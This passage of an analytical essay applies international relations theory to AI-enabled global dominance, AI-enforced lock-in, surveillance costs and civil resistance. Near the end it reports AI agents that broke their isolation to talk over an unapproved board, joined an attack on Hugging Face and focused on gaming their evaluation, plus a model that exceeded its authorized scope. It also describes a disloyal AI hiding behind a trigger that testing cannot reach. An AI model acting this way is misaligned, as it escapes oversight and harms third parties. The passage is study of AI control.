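Robert Gilpin explained in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) why this kind of order weakens. A rising state extends its control until further expansion costs more than it brings in. After that, the cost of defending its position tends to grow faster than its ability to pay. Allies leave the burden to the leader, its citizens want to consume more and invest less, and its technology spreads to competitors. In the example, the leader's share might fall to 30 percent while the cost rises to 35. The leader would then lose 5 a year and have a reason to stop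 paying, although the world would still gain 65. Gilpin thought that major wars had usually decided who would lead next.

Hegemonic stability theory doesn't strictly require a single leader. Duncan Snidal pointed out in 1985 that a small group of states can also provide public goods if each one's contribution matters enough for the others to notice when it stops. For example, if a good costs 20 and produces benefits worth 100, three states that each receive 15 percent of the benefits could split the cost and all come out ahead.

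Dominance through AI would make it much easier for a leader to pay for order. A country with most of the world's output would receive most of the benefits of peace and could afford almost any expense to maintain it. The decline Gilpin describes would also slow if the leader could keep its technology from spreading or replace expensive garrisons with machines.

But such a country would have less reason to keep trade open. In a simple model with no trade barriers, where everybody buys the same mix of goods, a country that produces a share *s* of world output imports a share 1 − *s* of what it consumes. At a quarter of world output, roughly the American share today, it would import 75 percent. (Real countries import much less, because transport is costly and people favor local goods.) At 73 percent of world output, the share implied by Davidson's comparison with the Industrial Revolution, it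 would import 27 percent. At 99.9 percent, it would import almost nothing. It might still want foreign minerals or land, but it could get those without maintaining an open trading system for everyone. Davidson's economic route also requires the leader to shut rivals out while pulling ahead, which is the opposite of what Kindleberger wanted a leader to do.

### Cooperation after the leader declines

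In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that cooperation can outlast the dominance of the state that organized it. Creating international rules is difficult without a dominant power, but keeping them is easier. Organizations such as the International Monetary Fund collect information, so governments can tell who is cheating. They also save governments from negotiating every bargain from scratch, and a government that breaks one promise risks losing the benefits of several others.

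Suppose each government gets a benefit of 3 a year from cooperating. A government that cheats gets 5 this year, but the others then stop cooperating with it, and it gets 1 a year afterward. If it values each year's gain at 90 percent of the previous year's, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14, so it cooperates without anyone forcing it to.

This works only if the others can manage without cooperating with the cheat. If the cheat is so powerful that they must keep dealing with it on any terms, it can take 5 every year, which is worth 50. A decisive advantage in AI would therefore remove the premise Keohane's argument depends on, at least for the dominant power. Smaller states could still cooperate through institutions, for instance on disease control or fishing, if the dominant power let them. If its dominance later faded, some of those institutions might outlast it, as Keohane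 would expect.

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argued that Keohane gave institutions too much credit. In his view, strong states create institutions, which survive in their original form only as long as they serve their creators' main interests. His chief example is NATO, which lost its enemy in 1991 but expanded anyway, mainly because the United States wanted it to. Waltz admitted that realists like himself had wrongly predicted the end of NATO, and blamed this on underestimating "America's folly".

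### The British and American record

Some of the history fits hegemonic stability theory well. Britain opened its grain market in 1846, when it was the leading industrial and naval power, and its 1860 treaty with France started a wave of tariff cuts across Europe. Trade collapsed between the world wars, when no state led the world economy, and recovered after 1945 under rules that the United States had largely written.

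The timing is less convincing. Germany raised its tariffs in 1879, when Britain still had the strongest navy and the largest financial center in the world. Britain kept to free trade until 1932, decades after the United States had overtaken it in manufacturing. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold and put a surcharge on imports, which helped bring down the monetary system his country had designed. Waltz took this as evidence that the creator of an institution drops it once it becomes inconvenient. But governments agreed to large tariff cuts in 1979 and founded the World Trade Organization in 1995, even though Western Europe and Japan had closed much of the economic gap with the United States. That is closer to what Keohane predicted, but it is a weak test of whether the rules can outlast the dominance of the country behind them, because the United States remained the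 largest economy throughout.

The British case offers little support for the theory's claim about peace. Britain's century of leadership included the Crimean War and the three wars that unified Germany. Britain had a large navy but a small army, and it could do little to stop Prussia from defeating France in 1870.

The theory rests on two cases, and each has other explanations. Between 1945 and 1991, the Soviet threat gave Western Europe and Japan a reason to cooperate with the United States, and from 1949 nuclear weapons made both superpowers cautious. Comparing two countries cannot separate the effects of leadership from those of a common enemy or nuclear weapons.

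### Would other states balance?

European history suggests that balancing, or arming and allying against a stronger state, happens reliably. Waltz listed the rulers whose attempts at dominance provoked it, from Charles V and Louis XIV to Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. But the pattern is not universal. In ancient China, the state of Qin defeated six rivals that failed to hold a coalition together, and had conquered them all by 221 BC. (Its empire collapsed about fifteen years later, after revolts from within.)

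In 1999 Wohlforth challenged the common view that other powers would soon balance against the United States. He argued that once the strongest state's share of power passes a certain threshold, a counterweight becomes too expensive for anyone to build. Layne disagrees with this conclusion but explains why the need for collective action makes balancing even harder. A coalition needs a strong member that can rally the others and protect them from punishment while they arm, and a unipolar world has no such state. The first country to move becomes a target, so each country waits for another to act.

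Waltz replied that unipolarity was the least durable of all distributions of power. He gave two reasons:

- A dominant state takes on too many tasks abroad and weakens itself. Waltz cited a study of 336 political systems by Ted Robert Gurr, which endorsed the view that empires decay mainly because concentrated power leads to its own misuse.
- Weaker states will worry about what the dominant state may do later, even if it behaves with restraint now.

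He conceded that his theory could not predict when balancing would return. The theory is therefore hard to test, because every year without a coalition is consistent with one forming eventually. It also doesn't narrow down the yearly risk to an order, which could be 5 percent or 0.05 percent.

In the early 1990s, Waltz and Layne predicted that new great powers would soon emerge. By 2006, Layne acknowledged that they had been wrong about the timing and gave three explanations. Other major powers had reasons to side with the United States as well as to oppose it. Problems at home held back Russia, China, Germany and Japan. It is also harder to balance against a state that is already dominant than against a rising one.

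Layne still thought that other states were responding, in less obvious ways. Under *soft balancing*, they use diplomacy, international law and organizations to obstruct the dominant state. Under *economic prebalancing*, they close the economic and technological gap before building up arms, which is how Layne read China's policy. *Leash-slipping* is his own term for states building up military forces to act independently, not because they fear the dominant state will attack. Waltz described something similar in Europe, where governments planned a rapid reaction force of 60,000 troops after seeing how much they depended on the United States in the Balkans. These categories describe real behavior, but they are so broad that almost any independent policy can count as balancing.

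Dominance through AI would strengthen Wohlforth's main premise. If the leader's economy and research grow faster than everyone else's combined, a coalition of all the other states might still be too weak to balance it. Better surveillance could also expose a coalition before it was ready. Layne's third explanation suggests that most resistance will come while the leader is still rising, because it has the best chance of working then.

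The same advance would weaken the reasons other states have had for tolerating American power. Layne summarizes four of these reasons from the political scientist T. V. Paul. The United States generally defends existing borders, it controls other countries indirectly instead of ruling them, it does not need to annex land to become richer, and most of the other major powers have nuclear forces that protect them from conquest. A strategic monopoly would remove that nuclear protection. AI might also make distance less protective. Countries in Europe and Asia have tended to worry more about their neighbors than about the United States, which is an ocean away, but distance does not slow a cyberattack.

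Countries would therefore fear the dominant power more and be less able to resist it. Whether this produces peace depends on whether their fear grows faster than their ability to resist shrinks. Prebalancing, or building the capacity to challenge the leader later, would also become more dangerous. A leader can tolerate this for years when a rival has to build factories and schools to catch up. But if a few large training runs were enough, the leader might treat an ordinary research program as the start of a military challenge.

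### Wars with the states that resist

Monteiro agreed with Wohlforth that a unipolar world has no wars between great powers, and he left open how long unipolarity would last. But he disagreed about the remaining countries, which he divided into major powers, which can deter the dominant state (in practice, those with nuclear weapons), and minor powers, which can't.

A major power has little reason to resist, because its survival is already secure. Most minor powers also comply, because opposing the dominant state is dangerous. But some have a hostile neighbor that the dominant state supports, or gain so little from the existing order that they are willing to risk resisting. Monteiro compared them to Japan in 1941 and to Egypt and Syria in 1973, which attacked stronger opponents because they found the prewar situation intolerable. In the challenge test, Wohlforth emphasized that the cost of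 resisting (*C*) is high for everybody, while Monteiro argued that the value of complying (*K*) varies and may be negative.

A small state threatened by one of two superpowers could ask the other for protection, but in a unipolar world it has to protect itself. Monteiro described two ways this can lead to war.

Under the first, the small state tries to acquire a nuclear deterrent, the one weapon that would make it safe. The dominant state could no longer threaten it in the same way once it had nuclear weapons, so it demands that the program stop. If the small state gives in, it will certainly remain at the dominant state's mercy. If it refuses, it will probably lose a war, but it might get the weapon in time. Some governments will take that chance, which gives the dominant state a reason to attack before the weapon is ready. An attack also shows other resisting states why they need a deterrent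 of their own.

The second starts when a small state makes a limited change, such as seizing territory, because it misjudges how much the dominant state will tolerate. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 believing that the United States would let him keep it. After Iraq's defeat, his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." Serbia made a similar mistake over Kosovo in 1999. Russia was its friend but ended up pressing it to accept NATO's terms.

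Monteiro supported the theory with a count of wars between states. He divided the wars by *great-power years*, in which a year with six great powers counts as six. The last row below divides the same wars by calendar years instead.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two superpowers, 1946–1989 | One great power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
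| Wars involving a great power, per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Average time between new wars involving a great power | 3.9 years | 14.7 years | 5.5 years |

Unipolarity looks by far the most warlike system in the first two rows, but falls in the middle in the third. The results differ because a nineteenth-century war fought by one great power left four or five others at peace, which lowers the average. In a unipolar system, there are no other great powers to include in the average. Monteiro's measure is the right one for estimating how often a great power should expect to be at war, but the last row is more relevant to how often a new war involving a great power will start.

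The 59 percent also depends on only four wars, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, which account for thirteen years. Eleven of those years come from Afghanistan and Iraq. Without them, the figure would be 9 percent.

Wohlforth (2012) made much the same complaint in a review of Monteiro's article, calling the measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan.'" He preferred to measure an individual's risk of dying in organized violence. By that and several other standards, he wrote, the world after 1990 was the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century. Both wars, he added, quickly turned into campaigns against insurgents on behalf of recognized governments, and these campaigns accounted for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. A theory about relations between states doesn't explain such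 campaigns very well.

Wohlforth also accepted two of Monteiro's criticisms. His 1999 theory had covered only the major powers, and it had not fully explained why they stayed at peace with one another. That peace also requires the dominant state to choose to stay involved and provide security. Monteiro thought that costly wars and opposition at home could lead it to disengage, leaving other states to fight among themselves. The American commitment was already fragile in the 1990s. In April 1999, during the air war over Kosovo, the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on whether to endorse the campaign.

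Monteiro cited the Kargil war, which India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir while the United States was busy in Kosovo, as evidence that a distracted leading state makes wars elsewhere more likely. The example is weak evidence, because Pakistan had been planning the operation for years. His account of nuclear proliferation has held up better. He described North Korea as holding back until the United States became more aggressive in late 2001, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Iran kept expanding its program, and American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

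Wohlforth published his review before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which brought back large-scale war between European states. The war would count against his theory only if the world was still unipolar by then, and scholars disagree about whether it was. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that no third country comes close to the United States and China. A reply from the Cato Institute, an American research institute, calls unipolarity "an artifact of the past". It also questions the claim that China's lag in technology, which would be hard to close, means it is not yet a peer.

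If China is already a peer, an American bid for dominance would have to bring down a second great power. Wohlforth's theory explains peace after rivalry has ended, but it doesn't explain how to bring down a rival peacefully. Chinese developers are perhaps six or seven months behind, so AI does not yet give the United States the kind of lead his argument requires.

### What AI would change in Monteiro's theory

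Monteiro wrote that his theory stops applying once one state can control the external behavior of all the others, so it doesn't cover a singleton. It does apply to any weaker form of dominance, where AI could make the problem worse.

A strategic monopoly would turn what Monteiro calls major powers into minor powers. If AI made their nuclear forces vulnerable, Russia, China, India and the other major powers would lose the security that gave them a reason to accept another state's dominance. Some would look for a new deterrent, perhaps an AI system of their own or a biological weapon, and the dominant power would have the same reason to stop them that the United States had to stop Iran.

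Aschenbrenner's proposed deal resembles the demand in Monteiro's first path to war. Aschenbrenner compared the deal to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, under which other countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for American help with peaceful nuclear technology. Most governments accepted that bargain, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than officials feared in the 1960s. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. In 1998, near the height of its relative power, the United States could not stop India and Pakistan from testing weapons. An AI version of the regime would also have to monitor a technology that almost every modern economy uses.

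A dominant power with a large enough lead might enforce the rules without invading, if it could find every illegal data center and disable it remotely. That would lower the death toll and might deter most governments from building one. It would also make each intervention easier to undertake. The United States withdrew from Somalia in 1994 after losing a small number of soldiers, and its long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq made the public reluctant to start another. Wohlforth hoped that the experience of Iraq would restrain later presidents, much as Korea and Vietnam had led Washington to rely more on proxy forces and covert operations. A state that fights with machines may not learn that restraint. It would be less likely to disengage, which removes one of Monteiro's causes of war, but it would have less reason to settle a dispute by negotiation.

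The dominant power might also make clearer what it will not accept. Saddam Hussein and the Serbian leadership both misjudged what the United States would accept, partly because American officials had not decided what that was. Better intelligence would help a dominant power detect a challenge early, but a weaker state would still have to guess at the dominant power's intentions, which may be harder to read if few people inside that state have a say in them.

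### Does a dominant power still need consent?

Ikenberry argued, more hopefully, that countries accepted American power because the United States had limited itself. In a passage that Layne quotes, he called American hegemony "reluctant, open, and highly institutionalized". But Layne thinks other countries have good reason to doubt that the United States is harmless.

Ikenberry's mechanism, set out most fully in *After Victory* (2001), starts with a state that has just won a major war and is at the peak of its power. Weaker states fear that it will either dominate them or abandon them. The winner offers to work through organizations with agreed rules, where weaker states can object to its decisions and sometimes block them. In exchange, the weaker states accept its leadership. The winner gives up some freedom, but it no longer has to force every decision through, and the rules may keep protecting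 its interests after its power declines. It helps if the winner is a democracy, because foreign governments can follow its debates and lobby its politicians.

A leading state has two reasons to restrain itself. Other states' consent makes it easier to lead, and institutions can protect its interests if it later loses its lead. AI might weaken the first reason. Suppose that, over the period the leader plans for, restraint requires concessions worth 5 and saves 8 in enforcement. The leader should accept the limits. If AI makes enforcement so much easier that consent saves only 1, restraint leaves the leader 4 worse off and is worthwhile only as insurance. If good institutions would be worth 30 to the leader after it lost its lead, it should still restrain itself as long as it thinks the chance of losing the lead is above about 13 percent.

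A leader that expects its position to be permanent has no need to insure against losing it. The more durable the order looks to the state that runs it, the less that state gains by making it acceptable to others. Durability and acceptability, both of which supporters of dominance hope for, therefore work against each other. In a 2025 post on chip controls, Amodei wrote that the controls could create a unipolar world, but that it was unclear whether this would last. If a future leader shares that uncertainty, it has a reason to behave well.

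The American record shows that the limits were never very tight. NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 without authorization from the United Nations Security Council. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and, in 2003, invaded Iraq over the objections of France and Germany. Waltz observed that most states obey most international law most of the time, but that strong ones bend or break it when they choose to. Even so, France and Germany did not leave NATO over Iraq or arm themselves against the United States. Decades of consultation may have built enough trust to survive the dispute. Or the allies may have had no alternative to the alliance, in which case self-restraint was never the main reason for their loyalty.

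Monteiro also objected that the institutions Ikenberry describes date from the beginning of the Cold War, so they can't be a product of unipolarity. The United States created them when it had a powerful rival and needed allies against it. A state might become dominant through AI without needing allies.

Some constraints on the dominant state or bloc could remain. Courts, elections and a divided legislature can hold a government to its treaties, if these institutions survive the concentration of power at home. The dominant power may also depend on foreign suppliers for a while, as the United States depends on the Dutch company ASML for chipmaking machines, though its AI could eventually design replacements. Its leaders may have moral objections to ruling by force, but their successors might not share them.

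Treaties and voting rules bind a leader only if others can punish it for breaking them. A leader could bind itself more strongly by giving other countries physical control over some of the technology. For example, it could spread the data centers that run its most powerful systems across several countries, each able to shut down the ones on its own territory. The systems could also require several governments to approve certain military uses. The leader would have to set this up while it still wanted something in return, and then avoid building a second set of data centers that nobody else controlled.

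## Replacing soldiers, police and officials with AI

Every regime so far has depended on people who could refuse its orders. A dominant power would have the same weakness as long as human soldiers, police and officials did its work. If AI systems took over that work and never changed sides, the regime might last for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case for this possibility. It argues that AGI would make it technologically feasible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

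A regime would have an even chance of lasting a million years only if its risk of collapse averaged about one in 1.4 million per year. The record of past empires suggests a yearly risk thousands of times higher.

### How a regime could last a million years

An institution's founders can write their rules down, but later readers have to guess how those rules apply to cases the founders never imagined. With AGI, the founders could teach an AI system their values, question it about difficult cases until its answers satisfied them, and store a copy. When a new dilemma came up, the institution could start that copy afresh and ask it for a ruling. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever someone has to interpret the US Constitution.

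Digital storage makes the original very hard to lose or corrupt. If an institution keeps several copies, the chance that random damage changes most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. If the copies are on different continents, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

AI systems then have to carry out the stored goals. Finnveden and colleagues call an AI system *aligned* with an institution if it pursues the institution's goals at least as well as a very capable and motivated human would, and fails only by accident, never by trying to undermine the institution. They say nobody yet knows how to build such a system reliably, but they think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than today's companies do. Human-level AI would be enough, and with no competitors, the institution could use slow, expensive systems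 and spend years studying how they work. The systems' goals would also only have to be close to the founders' goals. Someone who wants their values to last might well prefer one imperfect transfer to an AI over an imperfect transfer to every new generation of humans.

A loyal AI system's values might still change as it learns about the world, a problem called *value drift*. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state. It could also require copies that have seen little of the world to approve the decisions of copies that have seen more, and retest any system that began to behave differently. If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could build simpler programs to detect the argument and keep it from reaching them. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress, though that would have its own dangers.

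Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and that it can build far more loyal AI systems than there are people. It could then watch everyone who might threaten it. They note that rebels have overthrown governments either when the regime's own forces joined them or stood aside, or when the rebels defeated forces that stayed loyal. AI forces that never changed sides and were strong enough to defeat any rebels would prevent both.

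Natural disasters currently pose too great a risk for a regime to count on lasting a million years. The essay cites an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, or about one in a million each year. But large asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger civilization mainly by blocking the sun with dust, and AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored fuel until the sky cleared. A plague would not harm them either, so an institution run by AI could count as stable by this standard even after everyone it governed had died.

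The conclusion depends on several conditions:

- AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.
- People solve the alignment problem before AI that they can't control takes over.
- Most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself, or it is already dominant for some other reason.
- The institution tries to keep its dominance.

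This argument applies once one power has the uncontested dominance that Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope to achieve. It doesn't cover whether that power can reach that position without a war.

Finnveden and colleagues describe their arguments about storage and defeating enemies as solid. They are less certain that AI can carry out goals without drift, because they can't identify and rule out every possible cause. They are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stagnate completely. Leaving aside the chance of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years.

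These are claims about feasibility, and the essay mostly leaves aside how likely anyone is to build such an institution. It allows that almost nobody might want one whose goals they could never change, but gives a reason people might build one without planning to. A government could invest just enough to be safe for a few decades, use that time to make itself safe for centuries, and continue in the same way. Its yearly chance of collapse would then keep falling, as in the earlier example of a regime whose risk halves every year.

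MacAskill also writes that he isn't very confident that AI-enforced institutions and similar developments will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

### The cost of watching everyone

Secret police have always had too few staff to watch everyone. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees for about 16 million citizens, or roughly one for every 180. Democracies also collect more information than they can read. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, receives roughly 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to the Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*.

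AI could remove this shortage of labor. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a human-level AI system watches each disloyal person around the clock. In 2022, they write, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, one watcher for each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost

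8.2 billion × 8,760 hours × $10 ≈ $718 trillion a year.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* puts world output at about $118 trillion in 2025, so the bill would have been roughly six times that.

Newer chips reduce the cost, though by less than one might expect. Customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The H100 is a later Nvidia chip that does roughly three times the work of an A100, so matching the original eight A100s would cost about $7.31 an hour. A single H100 might be enough, because it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the low end of the essay's range for the eight A100s.

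| Watcher | Price per hour | Yearly cost for 8.2 billion people | Compared with projected world output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s, 2022 price | $10.00 | $718 trillion | 5.7 times |
| The same computing power on H100s | $7.31 | $525 trillion | 4.2 times |
| One H100 | $2.74 | $197 trillion | 1.6 times |
| Price needed to spend 1% of world output | $0.018 | $1.3 trillion | 1% |

Prices would have to fall by a factor of about 150 to 400 to bring the cost down to 1 percent of world output. *AGI and Lock-in* cites estimates that the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, this would take about nine to 34 years.

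But rental prices have recently risen. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that even six-year-old A100s cost more to rent than they did at the start of the year. These increases reflect a shortage, and newer chips may still offer more computing for the money. But a government that tried to rent 8.2 billion chips would create a far worse shortage. Running at their full 700 watts each, the chips would also use about one and a half times as much electricity as the world now generates.

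Constant human-level surveillance of everyone is therefore unaffordable today. It would become affordable if AGI brought the kind of growth that Davidson considers. If world output grew tenfold, prices would need to fall only about 15-fold to 40-fold. The essay relies on that kind of future, so today's price doesn't refute it. But the calculation suggests that a newly dominant power would still need human informants and police while it built up its supply of chips.

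### Cheaper forms of surveillance

A regime might not need anything so thorough. The American Civil Liberties Union estimates that existing AI models can analyze streamed video for roughly 10 cents an hour. Checking one hour of footage a day for every person on Earth would therefore cost about $300 billion a year. For another $200 billion, the regime could assign one H100 full-time to each person in the most suspicious 0.1 percent. The total is about 0.4 percent of world output, which a dominant power could easily afford.

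This works only if the first check picks out the right people. Suppose one in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people is plotting against the regime, and the check catches 99 percent of plotters but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 8.2 million people, only about 8,100 of them plotters, and miss 82 plotters. Closer surveillance might clear the innocent, but it would intrude considerably on their privacy. The 82 missed plotters would matter only if so small a group could do enormous damage.

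Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could probably leave most of life alone and concentrate on preventing dangerous weapons and unauthorized departures into space. It would have less need to suppress ideas than today's dictatorships, because it wouldn't matter if the population turned against it. Their main uncertainty is cybersecurity. A world run from one center might be vulnerable to a hack that would do only local damage in a more divided world. As few as 82 people, or even fewer, might be enough to carry out such a hack.

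These figures exclude the cost of cameras and microphones, although both are already common in some places. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) says China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras. It predicts that future systems will enforce every rule a government can think of the way speed cameras enforce speed limits, with an immediate fine for each violation.

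The figures also leave out the cost of acting on what surveillance detects. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a government that used software to detect tax fraud. The software correctly flagged companies that did not exist, as inspectors confirmed, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process. Fines can be issued automatically, but an arrest requires a police officer or a capable robot, and the cost of either can't be estimated from the price of computing.

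### Would the AI stay loyal?

One of the essay's safeguards against drift is a vote. Suppose that each AI system makes the wrong decision 1 percent of the time. If three copies decide independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 percent. With five copies it falls to about 0.001 percent.

Majority voting among copies of an AI system works best when the copies make errors independently. Cosmic rays and faulty chips strike copies separately, so voting protects stored data very well. But copies of the same system can make the same mistakes of judgment because they had the same training. Suppose each of three copies is wrong 1 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. If a tenth of each copy's errors come from a flaw that all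 copies share, the figure rises to about 0.12 percent. Adding more copies can never bring it below 0.1 percent, because they all vote the same way when the shared flaw appears.

Human soldiers differ in background and conscience, which makes them unreliable but also makes it unlikely that they will all fail in the same way at the same time. An army of copies of one AI system might obey perfectly for decades and then fail everywhere at once, after a change in the world that its designers didn't foresee. Such a failure would be rare, but for a regime that wants to last a million years, it is much more dangerous than the common failures of individual soldiers.

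Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only as a safeguard against drift that is effectively random. For shared flaws, they rely on testing the systems and inspecting their internal workings. An institution could simulate a crisis thousands of times without the system being tested ever knowing whether the crisis was real. But some situations are impossible to simulate. For example, recovering two huge prime numbers from their product can take longer than anyone can wait, even though multiplying them is easy. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until someone showed it the solution to such a problem. Its testers could not produce the solution, so they would never see the bad behavior. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose supervising any system that meets an unprecedented input and looking inside it for hidden intentions. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing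 to pay for it could eventually build AI transparent enough for this.

AI systems may turn out to have interests that matter morally. If so, a regime that constantly reset and interrogated them might be a moral catastrophe even if its human citizens lived well.

Events in 2026 suggest that developers are far from having this kind of control. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In August METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, described how OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

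METR's account suggests that voting could fail as a safeguard. The agents were meant to work separately but found a way to communicate, so their decisions were no longer independent. Since 700 is more than half of 1,200, a majority vote might have approved the attack.

The incident is weaker evidence about what a dominant power could eventually build. According to METR, the agents seemed focused mainly on how the evaluation was scoring them, which is very different from trying to overthrow anyone. Their developer was competing with other companies and could not take decades to proceed carefully, whereas the essay's institution could. People also discovered the incident and stopped it. The incident does show that a government that replaced its army with the systems of 2026 would be taking a serious risk. Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on speed, might require something close to that.

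### Why rulers have needed cooperation

In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has no more hands and eyes than anyone else, apart from those his subjects lend him. The political scientist Gene Sharp turned this idea into a theory of resistance in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). A ruler needs people to collect taxes, run the railways, pass on orders and carry them out. If enough of them stop, the ruler has no power left, regardless of their legal authority.

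Germany's Kapp Putsch of March 1920 is an example. Rebel troops occupied Berlin without a fight and declared a new government. Workers held a general strike, many civil servants refused to take orders, and the central bank refused to hand over money. The new government collapsed within a week, even though nobody had defeated its soldiers.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the violent ones. Their main explanation was that many more people can join a peaceful campaign. A large and varied crowd is likely to include relatives and neighbors of the police, which makes it harder for the police to bring themselves to shoot.

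The comparison doesn't prove that nonviolence causes success, since people may choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak. Nonviolent revolutions have also become less successful. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 percent had succeeded since 2010, compared with only 8 percent of violent ones. One possible reason for the decline is that governments have learned to respond better, partly through digital surveillance.

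Events in 1989 show how much can depend on a few refusals. In Leipzig that October, about 70,000 people marched past armed police and soldiers who did not fire. The Stasi had known a large protest was coming, but the warning was of little use to the government when its forces held back. In Beijing that spring, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government replaced him and found other officers who would obey.

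Chenoweth also observed that governments have rarely survived when at least 3.5 percent of the population took part in a campaign against them at its peak, a pattern known as the "3.5 percent rule". One exception is Bahrain in 2011, where the monarchy had recruited many of its police from abroad and Saudi Arabia led foreign troops into the country to support it. Police and troops with few ties to the protesters had little reason to side with them, and machines would have no such ties.

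### Would automation remove that leverage?

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if aligned AI systems did all the essential work, a population could no longer harm the regime by refusing to cooperate. Strikes would not stop production, tax boycotts would not empty the treasury, and there would be no soldiers who might refuse to fire on relatives in a crowd. People could still attack the regime, but it would be far stronger than they were and would expect the attack.

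Oil states offer a partial test, because their rulers can pay for an army without taxing many workers. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries and found that those that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) challenged this by following countries over much longer periods, and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they test only the loss of citizens' economic leverage.

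Officials have quieter influence than strikers because they decide how strictly to apply a rule. They can lose a file, warn a neighbor, or decide that a family has suffered enough. Bullock and colleagues identify automating this discretion as one of the main ways AGI could change government. They use a framework by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson in which liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong. AGI could push a country out of the corridor towards a "despotic Leviathan", a state that society can't restrain. It could also push it towards an "absent Leviathan", if AGI made companies and private groups so powerful that the state lost its authority. A dominant power would have to prevent the second outcome by keeping the best AI from its own citizens, as it did from its rivals.

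Some leverage would pass to the companies that supply the AI. According to the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, the US Department of Defense accepted a contract in 2025 in which Anthropic ruled out the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and for lethal weapons that act without human oversight. The two sides have since clashed. A supplier can restrain a government only while the government cannot switch to a more obliging company or copy the system and run it without help. A supplier that did keep control would itself be a danger to the regime.

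Automation would take time, and people would keep much of their leverage in the meantime. Like the declining state in Powell's model, they would have a reason to resist early, because they could not enforce a government's promise to respect their rights once AI had replaced the police.

But mass resistance to a gradual change is hard to organize, because each step may look harmless or even welcome. Automated officials, for example, could be faster and less corrupt than human ones. Resisting a worldwide regime would be harder still, because its opponents would speak hundreds of languages and have no friendly foreign state to shelter them. Mobilizing 3.5 percent of the world's population would also mean organizing 287 million people.

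A regime wouldn't have to automate everything to be much safer. If machines could control the capital for a week, human soldiers would know that a mutiny was likely to fail, and few would start one. But a regime that automated its police and still needed human technicians to repair the machines would depend heavily on a small group of people, who might realize how much power they had.

### Obedience without acceptance

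This argument concerns only obedience. In the challenge test, loyal machines make rebellion harder and more dangerous, but they don't increase what people gain by complying. A government that needs its citizens' work has to keep them fed, educated and reasonably willing, but if it no longer needs their work, treating them well becomes a choice.

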